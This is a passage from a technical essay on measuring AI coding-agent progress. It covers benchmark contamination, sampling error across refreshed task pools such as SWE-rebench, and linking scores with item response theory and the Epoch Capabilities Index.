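If an evaluator tests Haiku 4.5 on the same number of tasks from each month, uses February 2025 as the cutoff, and treats March to December 2025 as fresh, the fresh period would include five months that the training data may cover. With b at 0.5 and a at 0, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 5. Douven found that moving all the cutoffs by one month made little difference, but Haiku's two official dates are five months apart.

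The model's release date, which SWE-rebench uses, is a safer boundary. The model contains no information about tasks created after that date, unless the developer later adds some through its standing instructions. When measuring a drop in score, though, evaluators should leave out tasks created between the real cutoff and the release, because they belong in neither group.

### Designs that would isolate contamination

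Even with exact dates, older and newer tasks can differ in difficulty. Comparing exposed with unexposed models on the same tasks avoids that problem, but newer models are usually both more exposed and more capable. Xiao and Cheng tried this comparison with data on 12 models and found no unexposed model for 9 of the 11 benchmarks. In a larger set of 69 models, the few unexposed ones were old and weak, and the estimated effect on one mathematics test changed sign depending on how they weighted the questions.

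Assigning exposure at random separates its effect from that of difficulty. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 groups of small programming tasks. Each task has four possible answers, and the correct one depends only on a private fact that cannot be worked out from the task. Singh split the tasks into two balanced halves and trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half. For every task, one copy had seen the fact and the other had not, so the tasks' difficulty could not affect the comparison.

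Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. After Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points, so paraphrasing doesn't always remove the effect of exposure. However, Singh's tasks are artificial, and each training record appeared 32 times. The results show that exposure can raise scores, but they don't measure how much it has raised the scores of commercial models.

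Developers can measure the effect of leaked material on their own models' scores by training with and without it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports this comparison for one late stage of an open model's training. Removing benchmark material lowered scores substantially on some tests and not at all on others. Some of the losses may reflect missing practice rather than missing answers, because the benchmarks' official training examples were also removed. The result can also depend on when the models are tested. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), the advantage of small models that had seen test questions faded as general training continued, then reappeared after the final training stage, so a test just before that stage could have missed it.

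Outsiders such as benchmark authors could run a similar experiment on future models by writing a pool of tasks, publishing a random half with the answers and keeping the other half private. The halves would be similar in difficulty, share of faulty tests and mix of projects, so a later model's lead on the public half would measure the effect of publication. With 500 tasks in each half and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of that lead would be 3.2 points, so an effect of less than about 6 points could go unnoticed. Running a model from before the publication date on both halves would help correct for a chance difference in difficulty.

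This design would measure only the extra effect of publishing the benchmark if the tasks came from public GitHub projects, because the developers' fixes for both halves are already online. To measure the effect of leaked fixes, researchers would need code that is private at the start, such as a company's own projects, and would later release the fixes for a random half.

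## Why scores from successive task pools are hard to compare

Scores from a refreshed pool can change for two reasons unrelated to progress, even if no answers have leaked and every test is sound. The new tasks may be harder or easier on average than the last ones (difficulty shift), or a small batch may happen to contain more tasks that suit a particular model (sampling error). A rise from 60% on the spring tasks to 64% on the summer ones may therefore not reflect progress, though readers naturally take it for a trend. Running an old model on the new pool, as in the pool bracket of the first section, measures the combined effect of difficulty shift and sampling error.

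### How much of a difference can be chance

Suppose that two models attempt the same fixed set of 500 tasks. Both solve 56% of them, the newer model alone solves another 8%, and the older model alone solves another 4%. Their scores are 64% and 60%. The tasks that both solve or both fail say nothing about which model is better, so the uncertainty comes from the 12% on which they differ. If b is the share that only the newer model solves and c the share that only the older one solves, then for n shared tasks

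standard error = √[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ]

This gives √[(0.12 − 0.0016) / 500], or about 1.5 points, so the 4-point gap is more than twice its standard error.

Now suppose that the same two scores come from separate pools. The formula is then the one used earlier to judge whether two agents are tied, except that each score s has its own number of tasks n:

standard error = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ ]

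With 50 tasks in each pool, about what SWE-rebench collected in a month, the standard error is 9.7 points.

| Tasks | Standard error of the 4-point gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same 500 | 1.5 points | +1 to +7 |
| The same 50 | 4.9 points | −6 to +14 |
| Two pools of 500 | 3.1 points | −2 to +10 |
| Two pools of 50 | 9.7 points | −15 to +23 |

Scores from two monthly batches of 50 tasks are consistent with both a large improvement and a serious decline in agent performance. Even with 500 tasks in each pool, a 4-point gain could be due to chance.

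Testing two models on the same tasks makes their comparison more precise because models tend to fail the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses this with the covariance, which measures how much two models' results rise and fall together from task to task. The variance of the difference between their results is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice the covariance. In the example this is 0.2304 + 0.2400 − 2 × 0.1760 = 0.1184. With separate pools the covariance is zero and the variance is 0.4704, about four times as large, so each pool would need almost 2,000 tasks to match the precision of 500 shared ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance from shared questions "free" and recommends using it wherever practicable. With a refreshed pool, this reduction is available only when the models are tested on the same batch.

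Published error margins often leave out the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were drawn. Those on the SWE-rebench leaderboard cover only the variation between repeat runs on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on the 57 tasks for February 2026, with a listed standard error of 0.66 points. If the score is used to estimate performance on a different draw of 57 similar tasks, the standard error is about 6 points. More runs would hardly reduce this larger error, because they would repeat the same 57 tasks rather than add new ones.

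The omission seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true values 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

Both formulas also treat tasks as independent, although tasks from the same project tend to be easy or hard together. If each project supplies m tasks and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error of a score is √[1 + (m − 1)ρ] times what the formulas give. SWE-rebench's February tasks came from 46 projects, so m is barely above 1 and the correction is negligible. SWE-bench-Live's first release averaged 14 tasks per project. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, an even 14 tasks per project would make its standard error about 1.5 times as large. The actual increase would be greater because a few projects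 supplied far more than 14.

### How much difficulty has shifted

Badertdinov and colleagues ran 13 model entries on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 and again on tasks from March and April, with the same harness and prompt. Some entries differ only in whether the model reasons at length before acting (its "thinking" mode).

| Model | January | March–April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.5% | 12.2% | +3.7 |
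| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 15.2% | 16.6% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 13.2% | 13.7% | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3% | 4.8% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.7% | 3.2% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0% | 5.3% | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 21.7% | 21.3% | −0.4 |
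| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 11.8% | 11.2% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 13.7% | 12.2% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |

Nine entries scored higher on the March–April pool and four scored lower, with an average gain of about half a point. By that average the two pools were equally hard, but GPT-4.1, the strongest model, lost 4.4 points. Subtracting half a point from every March–April score to adjust for the average gain would make its loss look larger.

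GPT-4.1's 4.4-point fall may be luck, because the pools are too small to show whether the later tasks were really harder for it. The two published standard errors for GPT-4.1 combine to 1.3 points, but they again cover only variation between repeat runs. The published percentages imply pools of 117 and 105 tasks, and including the choice of tasks raises the standard error to about 5.5 points. Comparing GPT-4.1 with the other 12 entries removes some of the luck, because they all faced the same tasks. Those entries gained 0.9 points on average, so GPT-4.1 lost 5.3 points relative to them. If the gap between GPT-4.1 and the other entries varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of that relative loss is still about 4 points.

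Leakage also makes scores harder to compare. All four models released in 2024, before any of these tasks existed, improved on the later pool, by 1.9 points on average. The nine newer entries, which might have trained on some of the January fixes, hardly changed on average. These results would fit a later pool that was slightly easier and newer models that had a small advantage on the older pool. A 2-point gap could easily be due to chance here, but old models used to gauge a pool's difficulty should predate both pools.

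Even with unlimited tasks, no single correction for difficulty would work for every model. In a pool of 20 easy, 40 medium and 40 hard tasks, a strong model that solves everything except the hard tasks scores 60%, and a weak one that solves only the easy tasks scores 20%. If the next pool replaces 10 medium tasks with hard ones, the strong model drops to 50% and the weak one stays at 20%. If it instead replaces 10 easy tasks with medium ones, the strong model stays at 60% and the weak one drops to 10%. Both new pools are harder, but each lowers only one model's score. Real models also differ in the kinds of task they fail, so the scores of two equally strong models can move in opposite directions.

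From January to February 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-rebench rose from 43.8% to 57.4% and Kimi K2.5's rose from 37.9% to 58.5%, which reversed their order. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 57.6% in December to 52.5% in February. Nebius changed the leaderboard's rules for February, and because each batch has only about 50 tasks, the sampling error on each of these changes is about 9 points. The published scores don't show how much of Kimi K2.5's 20.6-point rise came from the tasks, the new rules or luck.

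Difficulty likely shifts between pools partly because the mix of small and large fixes changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly half of SWE-bench-Live's smallest fixes but few of the large ones, so if the share of the smallest fixes rose by 10 percentage points and the share of large ones fell by the same amount, its score would rise by about 4 points. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicts each task's difficulty from its structure and suggests reporting scores separately for each quarter of the difficulty range. If the boundaries between quarters stayed the same from pool to pool, readers could tell a change in the mix from a change in performance. However, the predictions reflect which tasks are hard for one reference agent, so they may be less accurate for others.

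Zhang and colleagues concluded from roughly level quarterly pass rates that SWE-bench-Live keeps "a consistent level of challenge". Those pass rates come from one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands. With roughly 250 tasks per quarter, the difference between two quarters' pass rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a real shift of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Other agents' scores could also change while this agent's stay steady, as the example of the strong and weak models shows.

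The clearest evidence of a large shift comes from LiveCodeBench. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) groups the results of 28 models by the month in which each programming problem appeared. After combining related models into 20 families, it finds that the same models' scores differ by 8.2 points on average between problems from adjacent months, and by 18.7 points between problems from 12 months apart. The benchmark has about 44 problems per month, so for a model that solves half of them, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 8 points. That could account for nearly all the difference between adjacent months but less than half of the difference over a year. Contamination may explain some of the rest, because many of the older problems predate the models' training cutoffs.

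### Pooling several months

The simplest way to reduce sampling error is to combine batches. The table assumes 50 new tasks a month and scores near 60%.

| Months combined | Tasks | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the change between two successive periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 3 | 150 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 6 | 300 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
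| 12 | 600 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

Halving a score's standard error takes four times as many months of tasks, so the pool includes older tasks. Under SWE-rebench's release-date rule, a 12-month pool can give clean results only for models that are at least a year old, and many of those are no longer on the leaderboard. Andriushchenko's package of 860 SWE-rebench tasks would reduce the standard error of a 60% score to 1.7 percentage points, but a model released in mid-2026 could have been trained on the fixes for most of those tasks.

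Nebius's move to larger batches, which AI-Radar reported, is a compromise. Increasing a batch from 57 tasks to 110 lowers the standard error of a score near 60% from 6.5 points to 4.7. A 10-point gain between two batches of 110 could still be luck, since the difference in scores has a standard error of 6.6 points.

A rolling average makes a chart look steadier without making changes easier to detect. The averages for January to June and February to July share five months, so if each month has the same number of tasks, they differ by one sixth of the difference between July and January. Averaging therefore shrinks the noise in that difference and any real change by the same factor of six.

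Pooling scores from several months also averages out changes in difficulty when tasks are harder one month and easier the next. But if tasks get steadily harder, the combined score reflects tasks that are easier, on average, than the newest ones.

### Recent scores as forecasts

People often use a benchmark score to predict how well a model will do on work it has not seen. Thomas and colleagues found that a model's recent scores predict its later ones better than an average over its whole history does. This supports refreshing the tasks for this purpose even if no answers ever leak.

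Thomas and colleagues ran 13 open models, six of them also in a thinking mode, making 19 entries, on 12 datasets of dated questions. The tasks include classifying patents, rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and answering questions about news or biomedical papers. They sorted each model's results by question date, hid the later periods, and compared ways of predicting the next period's score from the earlier ones. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

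| Prediction | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Score from the latest period | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2, a model trained to forecast time series | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest score cut the yearly error by about a third and the monthly error by about a fifth, but these gains are small in absolute terms, at about 1 point and 0.4 points respectively.

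Exponential smoothing is a compromise between the first two methods. It updates a running forecast with each new score:

new forecast = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous forecast

where α lies between 0 and 1, so the weight of an old score shrinks with every update. It clearly beat the latest score for months but not for years. Sampling error probably explains this, because a month has fewer questions than a year and its score is noisier. A maintainer who pools monthly batches might therefore do better to give old months less weight than to drop them all at a fixed date.

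The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, where using the latest month's score cut the error by 45.1%, from 15.5 to 8.5 points. None of the more elaborate methods did better, perhaps because older months are so misleading there. Contamination does not explain most of the advantage. When Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's training cutoff to make and test the predictions, the latest month's score still cut the error by 39%. The advantage also remained when they cut every month to 32 problems, which removed differences in batch size.

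Better forecasts of a score don't always help someone choose between models. Thomas and colleagues split each prediction error into the average error across all 19 entries and the remainder specific to each model. If the next month is harder for every model by the same amount, that shift falls entirely into the first part and can't change the ranking. Without the shared part, the advantage of using the latest month shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Choosing the model with the best latest monthly score was slightly worse than choosing by the long-run average, although Chronos-2 improved the choice.

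Across years, more of the advantage was specific to individual models, and choosing by recent scores roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than 2 points of accuracy. The long-run average failed worst on a dataset in which models sort scientific papers into subject categories by title. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode was the best model in 10 of them. This happened because the early years, when Llama had led, still dominated the average.

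Almost none of this evidence involved agents. The 12 datasets require a label or a short text, produced without tools, and LiveCodeBench requires a self-contained program. Bug-fixing tasks may change more slowly than news or more quickly than patents, and nobody has repeated the study on SWE-rebench's monthly batches. With 50 tasks a month, sampling error would also be a stronger reason for averaging than it was on most of these datasets, which have thousands of questions a year.

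### Predicting use and measuring change

A company choosing an agent for the next quarter should give the most weight to the newest tasks, because they most resemble the work ahead. But a researcher who asks whether agents have improved since last year needs the tasks to stay the same. If the benchmark is updated to suit the company, the researcher can't tell how much of a change in scores comes from the agents and how much from the new tasks.

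In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of small chat models on five benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness and bias, using the same 200 questions per benchmark each time. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 in a simulation in which the models' abilities stayed constant. Nearly half of the changes were declines. The simulation is only a rough guide to chance because it ignores that every model answered the same questions. But since the questions stayed the same, a shift in their difficulty can't explain the changes in scores, as it could if each generation had faced new questions.

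Some benchmark designers use numbered releases to try to keep scores comparable and tasks current. *RealClawBench* (2026), which draws its tasks from logs of developers working with agents, found that requests from a later period were similar but not identical to those from an earlier one. It therefore proposes frozen releases for leaderboards and newer versions to follow what people ask for. The study compared the kinds of task in each period but not their difficulty for agents, so similar logs could still yield different scores.

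*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, sets a stricter rule that evaluators should compare results only within one official release. Each release fixes the tasks, websites, code and system image, and any correction goes into a new release. This prevents false comparisons, but it also means that scores can't be tracked from one release to the next unless someone runs the same models on both.

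## Putting scores from different task pools on one scale

Examination boards set new exams every year so that candidates can't learn the answers in advance, yet universities have to compare marks from different years. To find out how much harder one exam was than another, the boards can repeat some questions in both or have some candidates take both. Psychometricians, who study tests and measurement, call the repeated questions anchor items. As *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains, they put both exams on one scale by holding the anchors' estimated properties constant between sittings. A refreshed benchmark can likewise repeat some tasks in both the old and new pools, or run some models on both.

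### Ability and difficulty

The theory behind these conversions, item response theory, gives each candidate an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In the simplest version, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, set out before adding to it, the chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A candidate whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. For a pass rate P, ability minus difficulty equals the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

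Some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones better than others do. A second version therefore multiplies the gap by a discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

When *a* is high, the chance of success rises steeply as a candidate's ability passes the question's difficulty. Strong and weak candidates do about equally well if *a* is near zero.

Fuller versions of the model put a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer, to allow for lucky guesses, and an upper limit, for questions on which even the best candidates are often marked wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the upper limit to detect wrong answer keys. A judge model rated the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged questions. An agent task with overly strict tests should also have a low upper limit, but so might a sound task that is too hard for every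 current model.

Abilities and difficulties have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties. Two pools analysed separately therefore have unrelated zeros, and linking them means finding the number to add to one pool's estimates so that both pools share a zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that all the tasks within a pool are equally difficult. Some reference models attempt both pools and score 50% on the old one and 40% on the new one. Their ability is the same both times, so the change in log-odds measures the change in difficulty:

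ln(0.50 / 0.50) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) = 0 − (−0.41) = 0.41

The new pool is 0.41 units harder than the old one. A new model scores 60% on the new pool, so it is 0.41 units above that pool's difficulty and 0.81 units above the old pool's. Its expected score on the old pool is 1 / (1 + e^−0.81), or about 69%.

Adding the 10 points that the reference models lost would give almost the same answer, 70%. Near the top of the range, however, adding 10 points would turn a score of 95% into an impossible 105%, while the log-odds method gives 97%.

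Real pools mix easy and hard tasks, which flattens the curve relating score to ability. If half the tasks in a pool have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of +2, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 lifts its score from 50% to only 61%, compared with 73% if every task had a difficulty of 0. To link pools with different mixes, evaluators need the difficulty of each task, or at least a separate slope for each pool.

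### How leaked answers spoil the link

The reference models may owe part of their 50% on the old pool to memorised answers. Suppose they would have scored 42% without them. The true difference in difficulty is then

ln(0.42 / 0.58) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.32 + 0.41 = 0.08

after rounding, and the new model's 60% converts to about 62%. The leak has added 7 points to the converted score of a model that never saw the old tasks. An older model that honestly scored 62% on the old pool is just as capable, but a chart would show it 7 points behind.

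If the reference models have instead seen answers from the new pool, that pool looks too easy and the new model's converted score comes out too low. The safest reference models finished training before anyone published the answers to either pool. Land and Bikel's method could also help screen candidates. One of the models they tested agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, which may mean that it had trained on the benchmark. Similarly, an agent that often passes tasks with unfair tests may have seen the answers.

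### Linking by shared tasks

A shared task can link two pools only if it stays the same, including its instructions, tests, container and time limit. But the longer it stays the same, the less useful it becomes as a link, because its answer has more time to leak and more models learn to solve it.

Leaked anchors distort the scale in newer models' favour. If newer models have memorised the anchors but not the fresh tasks, they do better on the anchors than their ability warrants. The fresh tasks then look harder than they are, and those models get too much credit for solving them.

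Saturated anchors cause a different problem. Zhou and colleagues analysed 11 benchmarks and found few questions with a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. If discrimination is 1 and the chance of success has no cap below 100%, such a model has at least an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, so its answer is weak evidence about whether its ability is 3 or 4.

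*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a way to keep extending the scale. The researchers keep a question as an anchor only if at least one reference model answers it correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model is too strong or too weak for the anchors, the system generates questions near the limit of that model's ability and adds them to the existing scale.

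Each extension adds another link, and the errors accumulate. If 12 monthly links each have an independent standard error of 0.1 units, the standard error after a year is 0.1 × √12, or 0.35 units, which is about 9 points for a score near 50%. Leakage is worse because it biases every link in the same direction. A bias of 0.05 units a month grows to 0.6 units in a year, or about 15 points.

LiveBench already has the overlap that such a chain needs, since each update replaces only about a sixth of its questions. But after about six months, none of the original questions remain, so every comparison over a longer period must use the chain. Using a private set of anchors only once or twice a year would require fewer links, but it would still expose the anchors to every company whose model is tested.

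Evaluators can also choose anchors whose relative difficulty is stable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. The same rule applied across model generations would drop a task that suddenly became easy for the newest models, as a leaked task might. It would miss a leak that had reached all the models from the start.

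### Linking by shared models

Evaluators can put two pools on one scale without repeating any tasks by running the same models on both. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* with results from more than 3,000 models, far more than any agent leaderboard has. They split the questions in each of five benchmarks into groups of at least 100, estimate difficulties separately within each group, and align the groups using the models, all of which had answered every question.

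A stored model has the same ability as last year, whereas a student who sits a second exam has learned something since the first. In this respect, models are better than people for linking scores across task pools. But old models can be hard to keep available. Companies withdraw them from their servers, and an updated model under the same name can't be treated as the same model. Evaluators can store open-weight models themselves, but these are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so their scores may be a poor guide to how hard the new tasks are for a strong model.

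The choice of reference model can change the result a great deal, as Badertdinov and colleagues' scores for 13 model entries on two SWE-rebench pools from 2025 illustrate. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, which would make the later pool 0.21 units harder. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 8.5% to 12.2%, which would make it 0.40 units easier. A new model that scored 40% on the later pool would convert to 45% on the earlier one through GPT-4.1 and to 31% through Maverick. Averaging the shifts of all 13 entries gives 38%. Each pool has little more than 100 tasks, so chance may explain much of the disagreement, but the disagreement would not be visible on a leaderboard that kept only one old model for linking.

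The harness also affects scores. If an evaluator upgrades it between pools and runs both the reference models and the new model in the upgraded version, the link between the pools corrects for the upgrade, as long as the upgrade helps all the models equally. That may not be true of a change such as Nebius's removal of the 80-step limit, which probably gives the most help to models that can work productively for longer.

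Competitions between agents can also link the scores of old and new models. In Murphy's Agent Island, seven agents talk, form alliances and vote one another out, and the eliminated players then choose a winner. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the players' skills. With two players, this is the same logistic formula as before, with ln λ as the ability and the opponent's ability replacing the difficulty. Old and new models play in the same games, so the method needs no anchor tasks, which could leak. After 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 had a skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 had a skill of 3.10, which gives GPT-5.5 a 64% chance of beating GPT-5.2 in a two-player game.

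The formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on which other models are playing. Murphy found evidence against this, because voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider. A company could therefore raise its models' ratings by entering more of them. Old models also have to keep playing to keep old and new ratings on the same scale, but Murphy retired some because of weak results, unreliable service or cost.

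### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The largest working example of linking is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models from several years on one scale even when they have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were a single question:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

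Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies.

The original data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The method can estimate missing scores because models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. As an invented example, suppose all slopes are 1, an old model scores 90% on benchmark A and 30% on B, and a new model scores 80% on B and 20% on C. B is then 3.0 units harder than A, and C is 2.8 units harder than B. Although neither model was tested on both A and C, the method can predict that the old model would score about 3% on C and the new one about 99% on A.

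Such a chain is only as reliable as its overlaps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Anthropic has adapted the index for internal use, with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page about the research group by an outside writer, too few results connect the internal and public data for the two sets of scores to be directly comparable.

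The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% interval for every other model's position relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page gives that model a score of 152. At its release in November 2025, it ranked second to a Google DeepMind model released six days earlier, which has a score of 153. In late 2026, Opus 4.5 ranked 61st of 240 and the top score was 173. The top score therefore rose by 20 points in about a year, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

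Epoch AI's formula can turn these numbers back into benchmark scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The expected scores are:

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 23% | 4% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 152 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 63% | 80% |
| 173 (top score, late 2026) | 90% | 99.7% |

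ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it can no longer distinguish between the leading models. WeirdML separates models across a wider range of ability, but less sharply. The index can keep tracking progress after some benchmarks saturate because harder ones still separate the models.

The trend holds under several changes to the data. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and found a median yearly gain in capability of 0.54 in the paper's original units, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks. They also compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with benchmarks that no developer had reported. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could be due to chance. The test used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily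 have missed a moderate effect of developers optimising for particular benchmarks.

Claims about the speed of progress are less certain than the ranking. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But the size of a gain depends on the assumed curve, and Ho and colleagues found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data as well as the logistic curve. They also estimated that frontier progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, but their method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

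The index has other limits that matter for refreshed pools. It includes agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but many scores come from outside sources with different harnesses. A new benchmark that almost every model fails tends to look harder than it is. Scores for old models can shift when Epoch AI adds data, even if nobody has retested them. In the 2025 paper, LiveBench counts as one benchmark with one difficulty, although its questions change. Entering each update separately would fix that but would also give LiveBench more weight, because splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its influence.

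### Whether difficulties stay the same

Shared tasks can link scores from different pools only if each task is about equally hard for all models of the same ability. Zhou and colleagues report stable difficulty estimates, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between estimates from random subsets of questions and those from the full set. But they used the same 12 models throughout, so the result doesn't show that a question's difficulty stays the same from one generation of models to the next.

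Li and colleagues tested this more directly. They estimated task difficulties from some models, then applied those estimates to newer models and to model families they had left out. They conclude that the estimates transfer "reasonably well".

Smaller differences between model families can still matter when scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour one family, such as Llama or Qwen, over equally able models from another. They kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences, preserved the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty, and rescored models that had not been used to select the questions. The overall order hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that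 had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% when the half was chosen at random. On the fifth, the selected half swapped no more pairs than a random half.

If the reference models used to link two pools all come from one family, their scores reflect how hard the new pool is for that family. A fixed correction wouldn't help, because no family had an advantage on every benchmark. Using reference models from several families would reduce the problem.

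Predicting the difficulty of new tasks from their text would save the cost of running old models on them. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tried this on 11 sets of questions, using several abilities per model instead of one. Their method predicted well which new questions a model would fail when the questions came from the set it had learned from. When they came from another set, its predictions were often little better than chance. These results may also overstate the method's accuracy, because the paper reports the 90th percentile instead of the average. A pipeline might therefore estimate the difficulty of next month's Python bug fixes from this month's, but not the difficulty of a new kind of task.

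None of these four studies tested agents. Changes to the container, time limit or harness can also make an agent task harder or easier, but don't affect an ordinary exam question. Properly testing the studies' methods on agents would require every model's result on every task, and most leaderboards publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such detail should be standard, and presents an archive of 10.7 million individual responses to more than 160,000 questions. Each dataset in the archive covers between 11 and 252 models. An agent leaderboard with a few dozen models and about 100 tasks would probably have enough data to estimate task difficulties, but not to reliably estimate discriminations or upper limits as well.

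### When the pools measure different abilities

A single scale works only if changing the task pool shifts all models' scores consistently. Evaluators can check this by calculating the conversion between pools separately from each reference model's scores. If the conversions differ by more than chance would explain, no single conversion is right for all models.

The customer-service tasks that Keren and colleagues generated fail this check. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both solved 72% of the original airline tasks, but Gemini solved only 34% of the new ones and Claude 64%. The new tasks are 1.6 units harder based on Gemini's results, but only 0.4 units harder based on Claude's. If another agent solved half of the new tasks, its score would convert to 83% on the old ones using Gemini's results and 59% using Claude's. A disagreement this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone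 with about 50 tasks in each set. The new tasks involve longer jobs and more difficult customers, which probably call for a different mix of skills.

The same problem limits the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken. More recently, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so someone choosing a coding agent by the overall index would have picked the weaker one.

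A high overall score doesn't guarantee good practical work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

Separate scales for each kind of task are an alternative, but they support narrower comparisons. For its maths and software indices, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from the relevant benchmarks. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every field. The resulting scores show which models are unusually good at coding, but not whether coding has improved faster than maths, because the scaling makes both rise at the same overall pace.

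This problem will arise whenever maintainers widen the scope of a refreshed pool. If Nebius adds other programming languages to SWE-rebench, it could keep the Python tasks as a separate series and link new Python batches only to earlier ones. A combined score for all languages would still be useful for comparing models on the same batch, but its conversion to the old Python-only scale would depend on how good the reference models were at the new languages.
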